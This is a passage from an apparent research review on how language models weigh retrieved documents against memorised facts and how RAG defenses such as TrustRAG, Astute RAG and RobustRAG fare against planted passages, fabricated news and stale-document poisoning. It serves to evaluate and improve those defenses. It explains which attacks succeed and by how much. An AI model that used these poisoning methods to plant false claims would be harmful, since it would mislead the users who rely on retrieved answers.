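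Without search, the models did about as well as chance on claim checks. With the saved search results, accuracy rose by 27 to 42 points, and the models answered 85.8% to 95.4% of the open questions correctly. So for most of these facts, models with no added defense used the search results over anything they had learned in training.

Most of the remaining errors came from answers that relied on snippets alone. Across all seven configurations, 6.4% of these answers were outdated (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened. For the open-weight models' answers about athletes, the rates were 20.2% from snippets alone and 2.1% with an opened page. Snippets about athletes often disagreed. At least one snippet gave the new club for 34 of the 47 athletes, and at least one gave the old club for 33. Luna's error about PayPal's chief executive also came from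 snippets alone.

These are correlations. The models that open the fewest pages may also be worse at judging what they read, and models may skip reading when they feel sure. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with the claims that 50 transferred players were still at their former clubs, varying only what three models could see:

| What the model could see | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
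|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page, in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Each cell gives the number of times the model endorsed the outdated claim. Two of the models almost never endorsed it when the page was in the prompt, but did so in about a quarter of the cases when they had to find the page themselves. The model gemma-4-31b did not open a page in any of its 14 failures.

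The errors also seem to have different causes in different models. Gemma-4-31b endorsed half of the old claims from memory, and steadily fewer as it saw more evidence. Qwen3-8b endorsed almost none from memory, but 16 after seeing the search results and 8 after reading the page. Its memory is therefore an unlikely source of those errors, which more likely come from old clubs in the snippets or in the career history that a player's page normally contains. If so, a prior check would not help qwen3-8b here.

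The citations also suggest that outdated answers often do not come from the cited page. When models had to give a source for their answer to an open question, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 citations for current answers.

In a harder task, the models had to find the one outdated line in a short fact sheet. When Walters and colleagues repeated the whole prompt after each page a model opened, 41 of 157 failures became correct answers. They suggest no single cause, but the result is consistent with models losing track of the task while reading long pages.

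### Inside the model when the page is present

Walters and colleagues also looked at how the old and new values compete inside three models. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's internal state partway through its layers and converts it into scores for the next word, as if that layer were the last. They wrote two prompts for each player who had changed clubs. Both contain a fact sheet that names the old club, and one also contains the player's current Wikipedia page. At each layer they computed

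$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = s(\text{new} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{new} \mid \text{no page}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{old}} = s(\text{old} \mid \text{page}) - s(\text{old} \mid \text{no page})$$

where $s$ is the score of a club's name. An ideal reader would raise the new club and lower the old one.

The footballer Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. In qwen3-8b, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 near the top of the network and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona. Gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle on the same prompt. Across the models, when the answer stayed wrong, the page still raised the new club's score, but by less, and it lowered the old club's score far less. The difference was clearest in gemma-4-31b, where the page lowered the old club's score by an average of 21.19 over the upper third of the layers when the model updated and by 0.48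 when it did not. When qwen3-8b failed to update, the new club was ahead for several of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the output.

So a wrong answer does not show that the model ignored the page. The page had an effect but did not displace the old value. The analysis covers only sports transfers, because club names are short enough to score by their first word pieces. Even then, in a third to a half of the replies, the model's first word piece was not among those scored. The analysis also describes the competition between the old and new values without testing what causes it. Hossain and colleagues did intervene in the kind of conflict they studied, by copying one layer's internal state from the dated question into the undated one. The preference switched to the new name in 72% to 85% of cases.

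The old club in this experiment came from the prompt as well as from memory. The fact sheet opens with "Here is what you know about Anthony Gordon" and lists Newcastle as a fact. Gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of 57 runs with the fact sheet, but endorsed the outdated claim in only 1 of 50 when it saw the page without one. The tasks differ in other ways, so the fact sheet may not explain the whole gap. TrustRAG's last step produces much the same prompt, with a passage containing the old value, labeled as the model's own knowledge, next to the retrieved text. If a model gives extra weight to that label, the memory passage could make it resist a correction it would otherwise have accepted.

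### Facts that change often

In contrast, the earlier paper *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported that documents change a model's answer less often when the fact is one that changes over time, and warned that retrieval would work less well for the facts that need it most.

One study counted how many times editors had changed each fact in Wikidata. It classified 2,495 facts with more than one edit as temporal and sampled 2,500 facts with no edits as static. For each fact, it took a real Wikipedia passage and made it false by replacing the answer with a similar name. Three 7-billion-parameter models then answered each question with and without the passage. An answer counted as persuaded if the passage changed it to the replacement name, and as stubborn if it differed from the replacement name and stayed the same.

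| Model | Persuaded, static | Persuaded, temporal | Stubborn, static | Stubborn, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

The persuaded share was 17 to 19 points lower for temporal facts, but the stubborn share was at most about three points higher. Most of the difference therefore came from answers that matched neither the passage nor the earlier answer, such as a third name. In these cases, the model used the passage poorly but did not persist in an old belief.

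Marjanović and colleagues also measured how far the passage moved the whole range of answers a model might give. They sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it, grouped each set by meaning, and averaged the divergence between the groups:

$$\text{CP} = \frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_r,\, p_u\big)$$

$R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the groups' average output distributions, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For Llama-2, the score fell as the number of edits rose, with a correlation of −0.27. This was the strongest relation found, stronger than the one with popularity, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the score.

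Fierro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with MULAN, a test set they published in the same year. They took facts that the model already answered correctly and confidently, stated a false replacement ("Imagine that ..."), and checked whether the model adopted it. Models adopted the replacement more often for facts that can change. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) re-ran both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced both results, and then applied each study's method to the other's data.

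The disagreement came mostly from the data. On MULAN's facts, changeable facts were also easier to update with the method of Marjanović and colleagues: Llama-2 switched to the replacement for 79.5% of them and for 70.4% of the unchanging ones. On the DYNAMICQA facts, MULAN's method gave lower success for temporal facts in three of four models. Dey and colleagues think the label "temporal" is part of the problem. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had only the minimum number of edits needed for the label, and such an edit may be a correction or a change of spelling. Some of the questions are about who directed a film, which does not change.

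They also corrected a mistake in the published code that had understated the models' knowledge. Even after the correction, the three models correctly answered at most 23% of the static questions and 18% of the temporal ones without a passage. For most questions, the models had no correct answer in memory for the passage to override, so a "persuaded" model had often just accepted an answer to a question it could not answer itself.

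Dey and colleagues ran MULAN's test on three sizes of Gemma 3, and only the middle one updated changeable facts more readily than unchanging ones. They conclude that it remains unclear whether documents reliably resolve such conflicts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a lecture by one of the DYNAMICQA researchers, repeats the original finding. Drawing on her group's later work, Augenstein also cautions that artificial test documents exaggerate how often models reject context, and that real retrieved documents seldom contain such conflicts.

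### A lone document, a prior answer and an instruction

Studies of stable facts disagree just as widely about how readily models follow a document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model answers after seeing one document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives, and the most important factor is how firmly training fixed the fact, which he calls parametric certainty. In the third, the instructions tell the model which source to use, and they outweigh everything else.

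He tested this on 450 questions from PopQA, a public set whose questions mostly concern films, books and other creative works. The document was a single false sentence, such as one that names the wrong director. For the second situation, he tried two designs. One stated the model's earlier answer in the prompt, and the other included it as the model's own turn in the conversation. For the third, he used 100 of the questions and told the model that the document might contain errors and to use its own knowledge.

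The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | Document alone | Prompt reports the model's earlier answer | Earlier answer stands as the model's own turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 94% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 70% | 73% | 51% |
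| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 80% | 53% | 71% |

DeepSeek's 53% partly reflects hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in that condition chose neither answer.

As a stand-in for certainty, Jeripity Venkata used the number of monthly views $v$ of the subject's Wikipedia page, and fitted

$$\log\frac{P(\text{follows document})}{1 - P(\text{follows document})} = \beta_0 + \beta \,\log(v+1)$$

to the answers in the fourth column. The slope $\beta$ was between −0.38 and −0.50 for every model, which means that the odds of following the document fall by about a third each time page views rise 2.7-fold. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 95% of the least-viewed subjects and 71% of the most-viewed. For Gemini the effect was small and disappeared under a stricter analysis.

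This supports the earlier suspicion that a check would be strictest about the best-known facts. It doesn't settle the dispute about facts that change often. Jeripity Venkata tested edit counts and found no effect, but his facts were mostly stable, and he counted all edits to a subject's entry, not just those to the fact in question. He names a test on changing facts as a priority for future work.

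The figures also depend on wording, model size and further training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question. Larger models relied on memory more often. But in Qwen3-14B, replacing the ordinary question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. All 31 models followed the context more when a fluent passage of about 120 word pieces replaced the bare statement. Further training as an assistant raised reliance on memory by 21 points in one family of models and lowered it by 13 in another.

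### Whether the results conflict

Only DYNAMICQA and MULAN contradict each other directly, and Dey and colleagues trace most of that to how the two sets label a fact as changeable. The other studies put different documents in front of the models:

| Test | Facts | Document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues, page in the prompt | Clubs of players who moved in 2026 | True and current Wikipedia page | Old claim endorsed in 0 of 50, 1 of 50 and 8 of 49 cases |
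| Marjanović and colleagues | Edited and unedited Wikidata facts | Real passage with a false name swapped in | False name adopted for 45–61% of edited facts, 61–78% of unedited |
| MULAN, re-run by Dey and colleagues | Facts that can change, and facts with one fixed answer | One false sentence | Adopted for 52–72% of changeable facts, 30–60% of fixed ones |
| Jeripity Venkata, document alone | Mostly stable facts about creative works | One false sentence | Adopted in 85–99% of cases |

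Of the studies in the table, only Walters and colleagues' gave models true updates to facts that changed after training. The other three measured how readily models accept falsehoods. Swapping a name into a passage about someone else leaves clues that something is wrong, so a model that rejects the new name may be reading well. A current Wikipedia page about a transferred player, however, is consistent throughout and usually explains the change.

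Another difference is that Marjanović and colleagues used older models, from 2023 and 2024, and they expected the effect to be weaker in larger ones. On the evidence so far, a recent model given one clear, current document will usually follow it. The finding on often-changing facts depends too much on its data to overturn that. But the finding does not come from true updates, so nobody has shown that the effect disappears for true updates.

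The players are a narrow sample, however, because a player's club is a short answer that usually appears in the first line of a page. For the drug labels, a model has to find the new clause in a long section, and only 5 of 62 sets of search snippets contained that clause. Walters and colleagues did not run the page-in-prompt test on the drug labels.

### How much resistance a check would add

Without any defense, models show little resistance to a correction when the document is present and the prompt is neutral. Two of three models endorsed at most one outdated claim in 50, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a lone document at least 98% of the time. When a search assistant without a defense misses an update, it is largely because it does not open the relevant page or repeats an old snippet. Checking documents against the model's own knowledge fixes neither problem, and could make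 the second worse by favoring the old snippets.

This openness is no virtue in itself. Jeripity Venkata's documents were false, so the same 98% describes how easily one planted sentence would succeed.

His conditions resemble the steps of a check closely enough to suggest which step causes most of the rejections. TrustRAG puts the model's memory passage in the same prompt as the documents, as in the table's third column. In that condition, the share of documents followed fell by at most five points for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, and by about 15 for Llama and DeepSeek. If a developer instead ran the check as one continuing conversation, with the memory passage as the model's own earlier reply, GPT-5.5 would follow closer to 84% of the documents, and closer to 71% of those about well-known subjects.

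The instruction has a far greater effect. When the prompt warned of errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the document fell to between 6% and 12% for the same three models. TrustRAG's final prompt contains a similar warning but leaves the choice to the model, so its effect should fall between those of the two conditions. A slightly firmer warning could bring a system much closer to rejecting everything new. For models that follow instructions closely, acceptance of true updates may therefore depend more on how a check is worded than on whether it consults memory.

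If these figures carried over to changed facts, GPT-5.5 would miss one or two true updates in a hundred with no check, 16 if it had first committed to the old value, and 94 if it were instructed to trust its own knowledge. The actual rates could be lower, because a model may find a new chief executive more plausible than a wrong film director. They could also be higher, because models may remember who holds the best-known offices more firmly than they remember most of the films in PopQA. Settling this would require giving the same models true updates to facts they firmly remember, with and without a check, and none of these studies did that.

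## What the defenses score on static and on time-sensitive questions

Most published scores for defenses that check documents against the model's own knowledge come from static question sets. These sets can test whether a defense blocks planted documents, but they contain almost no true updates that it could wrongly reject. A few later tests use recent news, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of TrustRAG or Astute RAG on facts that changed after the model's training cutoff.

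### TrustRAG and Astute RAG on static questions

Zhou and colleagues scored both defenses on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with five retrieved passages per question. The first table gives accuracy without planted passages. "Memory alone" means the model answered without retrieval, and "plain RAG" means it read the passages without a defense.

| Question set | Model | Memory alone | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
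|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 71% | 75% | 82% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 71% | 65% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 64% | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| MS-MARCO | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 79% | – | 85% |
| MS-MARCO | GPT-4o | 80% | 81% | 85% | 89% |

The table omits one Astute RAG score because Zhou and colleagues report the same eleven numbers for Astute RAG on MS-MARCO as for InstructRAG on HotpotQA, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

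Both models answered Natural Questions about as well from memory as with retrieval. Llama's score rose when a defense combined the retrieved passages with the model's memory, by four points with Astute RAG and by 11 with TrustRAG. When Zhou and colleagues removed the memory passage from TrustRAG, Llama's accuracy without an attack fell from 82% to 64% on Natural Questions, from 85% to 75% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 67% on HotpotQA. Mistral Nemo 12B, however, scored exactly the same with TrustRAG as with plain RAG on all three sets.

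The next table shows the effect of one planted document per question. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Question set | Model | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% / 73% | 77% / 11% | 82% / 9% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 56% / 39% | 82% / 6% | 83% / 4% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 27% / 81% | 65% / 16% | 66% / 18% |
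| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 52% / 48% | 78% / 22% | 84% / 6% |
| MS-MARCO | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% / 70% | – | 83% / 11% |
| MS-MARCO | GPT-4o | 67% / 24% | 77% / 13% | 86% / 8% |

Both defenses stop most of these attacks. With Llama, both did worst on HotpotQA, where the model's own memory was also weakest. With five planted documents per question, TrustRAG did better than Astute RAG because its clustering stage removes near-identical texts. In that setting, Llama scored 83% on Natural Questions with TrustRAG and 61% with Astute RAG, which has no such stage and gives more weight to claims that more documents support.

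### When planted texts take every place

That 83% is the most striking score in the paper. Zhou and colleagues call the setting a poison rate of 100% because they planted five texts for five places. Plain RAG scored 2%, while TrustRAG scored one point higher than it did with no attack. Explaining the correct answers requires knowing how many of the five places the planted texts actually took.

Zhou and colleagues measured this for three kinds of planted text. Each cell below gives the planted share before and after the clustering stage.

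| Planted texts | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question at the front | 95.8%, then 1.0% | 100%, then 0% | 89.4%, then 2.0% |
| Without the question | 48.0%, then 10.0% | 98.6%, then 1.0% | 36.0%, then 7.0% |
| Written from more varied prompts | 29.2%, then 22.0% | 87.6%, then 50.0% | 20.2%, then 17.0% |

The TrustRAG paper states that its main experiments used planted texts without the question. But *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a review of 21 defense evaluations, found that TrustRAG's released code puts the question in the planted text. Llama's scores are consistent with the code. With one planted text per question and no question at the front, planted texts took 10.8% of the places on Natural Questions, which means the retriever found 54 of the 100 texts. Yet Llama with plain RAG gave the attacker's answer to 73 questions. The TrustRAG scores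 for Mistral, however, match those for texts without the question, so the two models may have been tested on different texts.

If Llama's texts did begin with the question, planted texts took about 479 of the 500 places on Natural Questions. The remaining 21 genuine passages could have appeared for at most 21 questions, so at least 62 of the 83 correct answers came without any genuine passage, which leaves the model's memory as the source.

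The result on HotpotQA is firmer. Planted texts made up at least 98.6% of the retrieved passages, whether or not they contained the question, so at most seven genuine passages were retrieved across 100 questions. Llama with TrustRAG still answered 67 questions correctly, so at least 60 of those answers came from the model's memory.

Yet Llama scored only 38% on HotpotQA when it answered from memory in the ordinary way. Part of the difference may come from TrustRAG's prompts, which have the model write a passage first and then assess it. Part may come from the scoring. For plain RAG with one planted text, accuracy and attack success add up to 108%, so some answers must have counted as both correct and successful attacks. This would happen if an answer counted as correct whenever it contained the right name, which would favor longer answers.

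Falling back on memory is sensible when every document is suspect, and it works on these questions. For a changed fact, the model would return the old value unless it happened to guess the new one, because the clustering stage would have left it nothing else to use. The check itself would not cause this error, since no true report would have reached it. A prior check does harm only when it rejects a true report among the retrieved documents, and none of the poison rates in these tests creates that situation.

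Wang and colleagues used a similar standard for Astute RAG, and they note that it was the only method to match or exceed the model's memory when every retrieved passage was unhelpful. Matching the model's memory is a demanding standard for stable facts but a very low one for facts that have changed since training.

### RobustRAG and voting across documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests RobustRAG on recent questions. This defense does not check documents against the model's own knowledge. The model answers the question from each of ten passages separately, or says "I don't know" if a passage is irrelevant, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

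The main version then counts keywords. If $n$ passages produced an answer, RobustRAG keeps the keywords that occur in at least $\mu$ of the answers, where

$$\mu = \min(0.3\,n,\ 3)$$

It gives the model the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, and the model writes a final answer from them. With ten answers, a keyword needs three votes to survive. A keyword with a single vote survives only if three or fewer passages produced an answer.

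Suppose that eight of the ten passages name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, one names Enrique Lores and one is irrelevant. The nine answers give a threshold of 2.7, so RobustRAG keeps Chriss and discards Lores, the correct name, without consulting the model's own knowledge. If three passages named Lores, both names would pass the threshold, but the model would receive them without counts, dates or sources and might choose the one it learned in training.

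Xiang and colleagues can also prove, for some questions, that an attacker cannot change the answer. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question, the answer drawn from each passage counts as a vote. If the leading option is more than $k'$ votes ahead of the runner-up among the passages that the attacker cannot displace, $k'$ planted passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer provably stays correct under such an attack.

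The same proof limits how well the system can follow updates. If nothing written in one passage can change the answer, a true report of a change can't do so. When the first such report appears in one passage and the other nine still support the old value strongly enough for a certificate, the system will keep giving the old value.

The RealTimeQA results below are for the keyword version, tested on 100 short-answer questions with passages from Google Search. In the attacked columns, one of the ten passages is a PoisonedRAG text, and each cell shows accuracy followed by attack success rate.

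| Model | Memory alone | Plain RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified | Plain RAG, attacked | RobustRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 69% | 59% | 45% | 16% / 80% | 57% / 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 61% | 57% | 49% | 9% / 76% | 55% / 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% | 51.6% / 31.6% | 51.6% / 4.6% |

Voting lowered accuracy by four to ten points when there was no attack, and it cut attack success to between 4.6% and 7%. It did not raise GPT-3.5's average accuracy under attack. It mostly replaced the attacker's answers with other wrong answers or no answer.

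OpenAI gives September 2021 as GPT-3.5's cutoff, and Meta gives September 2022 for most of Llama 2's training data. Mistral AI has not published a cutoff for Mistral 7B. RealTimeQA began in June 2022, so all its questions were new to GPT-3.5, and the scores of 2% to 8% from memory suggest that the other two models also knew few of the answers. Most of the questions concern events, so the test shows that voting can protect recent information when the model has no answer in memory, but not what happens when most of the retrieved pages are outdated.

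A second version of RobustRAG can fall back on the model's memory. It averages the model's next-word predictions across the passages, and if the top two words are nearly tied, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any documents. Xiang and colleagues turn this fallback off for short answers because it can introduce errors, but use it for long texts such as biographies. If half the passages reported a person's new job and half the old one, the choice between them would depend on the model's memory.

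### Later tests on news and conflicting sources

The later test that comes closest to measuring whether defenses accept updates is in forecasting, where a model reads news and estimates whether an event will happen. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) examines two defenses against a single fake article. One divides the retrieved articles as RobustRAG does, and the other has the forecasting model judge and filter passages. The paper measures attack success and, on days without an attack, how many decisions the defenses change, how often the system declines to make a forecast, how accurate it is, and how it responds to genuine news. It concludes that existing defenses give "Partial Protection at a High Price".

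The response to genuine news is nearly the same as the update acceptance rate, and few evaluations of defenses include it. However, a forecast is a probability, so the system can adjust it partially, while a question about an officeholder requires the system to choose one name. Neither defense explicitly compares articles with an answer from memory, although a model acting as judge may use its own knowledge.

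*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) also studies attacks on forecasts that use fabricated news. It tests three forecasting models and three defenses on 500 questions with known outcomes, with strict controls to keep the models from seeing later information. A placebo separates the effect of false news from the ordinary variation caused by adding any article.

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on two datasets whose conflicts are less artificial. On RedditQA, a set of Reddit posts with natural factual errors, accuracy rose from 27.3% with plain RAG to 72.2%. RAMDocs is a better test of documents the model cannot check, because it builds on questions about different people or things with the same name, and the model scored only 5.8% from memory alone. With Llama 3.3 70B, plain RAG scored 32.6%, Astute RAG 31.8% and TrustRAG 39.6%. When the model's memory is of little use, consulting it adds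 only seven points over plain RAG for TrustRAG and nothing for Astute RAG.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests TrustRAG and Astute RAG against many attacks, using versions of HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. It doesn't test how they handle facts that changed after training.

### Why static sets hide the cost

Even if a static set contained some changed facts, a test of 100 questions would be too small to reveal the cost. At an accuracy of 82%, the standard error is

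$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points, so the 95% range runs from about 74% to 90%. TrustRAG's own results show this noise. On Natural Questions without an attack, it scored 82% with Llama 3.1 8B but 76% with the far larger Llama 3.3 70B, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with model size.

Suppose that 2% of the questions concern changed facts and that the check rejects 60% of the true updates. Both numbers are assumptions. If every accepted update would have led to a correct answer, accuracy falls by

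$$0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.012$$

or 1.2 points, less than a third of the standard error. A defense that gets most news wrong would look the same as one that gets it right.

An evaluator would need about 1,000 questions to bring the standard error down to 1.2 points. To detect the loss reliably by comparing two independent scores (an 80% chance at the usual 5% significance level), they would need about 16,000 questions for each system. Comparing the systems question by question would take fewer, but still at least 500, because a 1.2-point loss would change only six answers in 500, and six changes in the same direction are the fewest that reach significance. With 100 questions that all concern changed facts, the same 60% rejection rate would stand out, with a standard error of about five points.

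The 2% is also generous. The passages for these sets come from collections made years before Meta trained Llama 3.1, so they can contain almost nothing about events after its cutoff. A system may even score higher by keeping to its memory when the answer key is outdated.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* does not report a false-positive rate, the share of genuine documents that a defense removes, for TrustRAG or SeCon-RAG. Zhou and colleagues report the share of genuine passages that survive clustering, which gives the false-positive rate for that stage, but clustering does not use the model's own knowledge. For changed facts, the relevant rate is that of the second stage, where the model drops documents as conflicting.

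### Failures that a defense introduces

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how an attack success rate can hide harm that the defense itself causes. For each question they save four answers, with clean or poisoned documents and with the defense on or off, and keep everything else the same. Let $P$ be the share of questions on which the defense removes the attacker's answer under attack, and $J$ the share on which it introduces that answer where the undefended system had not given it. The net reduction is

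$$N = P - J$$

They also measure $H$, the increase in the attacker's answer when the documents are clean.

The evaluation used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, mainly with Llama 3 8B. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG prevented 20 of the attacker's answers but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. RobustRAG's keyword version prevented 15 and introduced 15. With five planted passages, TrustRAG prevented 65 and introduced one.

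These counts come from searching each answer for the attacker's answer as a string. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of TrustRAG answers that had changed. Sixteen of the 20 preventions were real, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14, the system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model instead judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim, it counted 11 endorsements with TrustRAG and 35 with no defense.

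The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching counted 46 attacker's answers for TrustRAG and 42 for RobustRAG's keyword version (fewer is better), while the judge counted 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for RobustRAG. People agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict about endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26.

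When Dahal and Xiong added a mild instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsement of the attacker's answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that models largely ignored a false document when told to use their own knowledge. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a warning alone does not make a model fall back on its memory.

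The results don't settle whether TrustRAG kept its accuracy on clean questions. On 200 other HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 29 of its answers correct and 147 uncertain, so the true number correct could be anywhere from 29 to 176. Without a defense, the range was 87 to 167. Dahal and Xiong adapted parts of each defense to a common setup, so the systems they tested differ somewhat from the originals.

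Their questions were static. Testing changed facts would require one more measure, because $P$ and $J$ track only the attacker's answer and would not change if a defense turned a correct current answer into an outdated one.

### A matched test

This four-answer design could test prior checks on facts that changed after every tested model's cutoff and for which each model still gives the old value. For each fact, the evaluator would prepare two otherwise identical sets of passages, one with a report of the true new value and the other with an equally plausible report of a value that was never correct.

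The system answers each version with the defense off and on. For $M$ facts, with true new values $v_i$ and false ones $f_i$, the two main results are

$$\text{update acceptance rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\,[\text{answer} = v_i \mid \text{true report}]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\,[\text{answer} = f_i \mid \text{false report}]$$

A defense that only checks whether a document contradicts the model's memory should accept true and false reports of change equally often. The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well a defense distinguishes real changes from invented ones.

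Suppose that plain RAG follows 95% of attackers' false reports and 95% of true updates. One defense lowers the attack success rate to 9% and the update acceptance rate to 10%, and another lowers them to 9% and 80%. The two defenses could have identical scores on Natural Questions, but they differ in how many true updates they lose per attack stopped. Per 100 reports of each kind, the first loses 85 updates to stop 86 attacks, and the second loses 15 to stop the same number.

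If the evaluator only swaps a name in a real article, the rest of the text may show that the report is false, as may have happened with the passages that Marjanović and colleagues altered. False reports should therefore be consistent throughout, with dates and sources as specific as those in the true ones. The evaluator should also vary how many of the retrieved passages report the change, from one to all, and include outdated pages among the rest. Some true reports should be word-for-word reprints, since TrustRAG's clustering stage may remove these before the model compares the passages with its memory.

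The test should also include facts that have not changed. Attackers can announce a change that never happened, in which case the model's memory is right and the check should help. Scores on these facts should be reported beside the others, because an operator needs to know how much the check helps and how much harm it does.

Each answer should be scored as the new value, the old value, the false value, or no clear answer. String matching would be misleading for a reply like "Lores, who succeeded Chriss", which mentions two names but gives only one as the answer. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including those it marks as uncertain.

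Such a test does not need to be large. With 225 facts, the number Walters and colleagues collected, the standard error of an acceptance rate is at most 3.3 percentage points. But their set contains only 13 changes of company officer, so it would give only a rough figure for questions like TrustRAG's running example.

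## Outdated documents and false claims of change

Many wrong documents in a collection are simply outdated. Web pages and company files stay available after their facts have changed, and Walters and colleagues found such pages in a large share of ordinary search results. An obvious remedy is to trust the newer of two conflicting texts. That would help with PayPal, where the older pages name Alex Chriss and the announcement names Enrique Lores.

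A document's date does not show whether its content is current. A page from last week can repeat a figure from last year, and a small correction can give an old page a new date. A document can also report a change before it takes effect. In mid-February 2026, the newest reports named Lores as PayPal's next chief executive, but Jamie Miller held the job until March 1. Many documents have no date, and an attacker can put any date on a planted one.

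### How often outdated documents replace correct answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official source withdrew or replaced earlier guidance. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

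Each item has a question, the current answer, the old answer, and two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer. The outdated document gives advice that was once official.

An answer counts as poisoned only if the model was right without retrieval and wrong after reading the outdated document. For a model $m$, let $E_m$ be the questions it answers correctly from memory, $y_i^*$ the current answer to question $i$, and $\hat{y}_{m,i}$ the model's answer after reading the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

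$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i \in E_m}\mathbb{I}\,[\hat{y}_{m,i} \neq y_i^*]$$

This rule separates the harm done by retrieval from mistakes the model would have made anyway. It also limits the measure to questions where the model's memory is current, which is where checking documents against that memory works best.

On medical questions, an outdated document with a neutral heading made 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers wrong, and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. When Ahmed and colleagues told the models to follow the dated document if it conflicted with what they already knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Without the instruction, labeling the outdated document as current raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had little effect on Llama's.

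A developer might well write that instruction, because it makes a model accept news that contradicts its memory. Jeripity Venkata tested the opposite instruction, which made most models reject the document. Neither instruction helps a model tell a current document from an old one.

With the instruction to follow the document, the poisoning rates in the four fields were:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
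|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.1 70B gave more current medical answers from memory than the 8B model, but it also switched away from more of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly from memory, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. These samples are small, and the medical result should not be generalized to the other fields.

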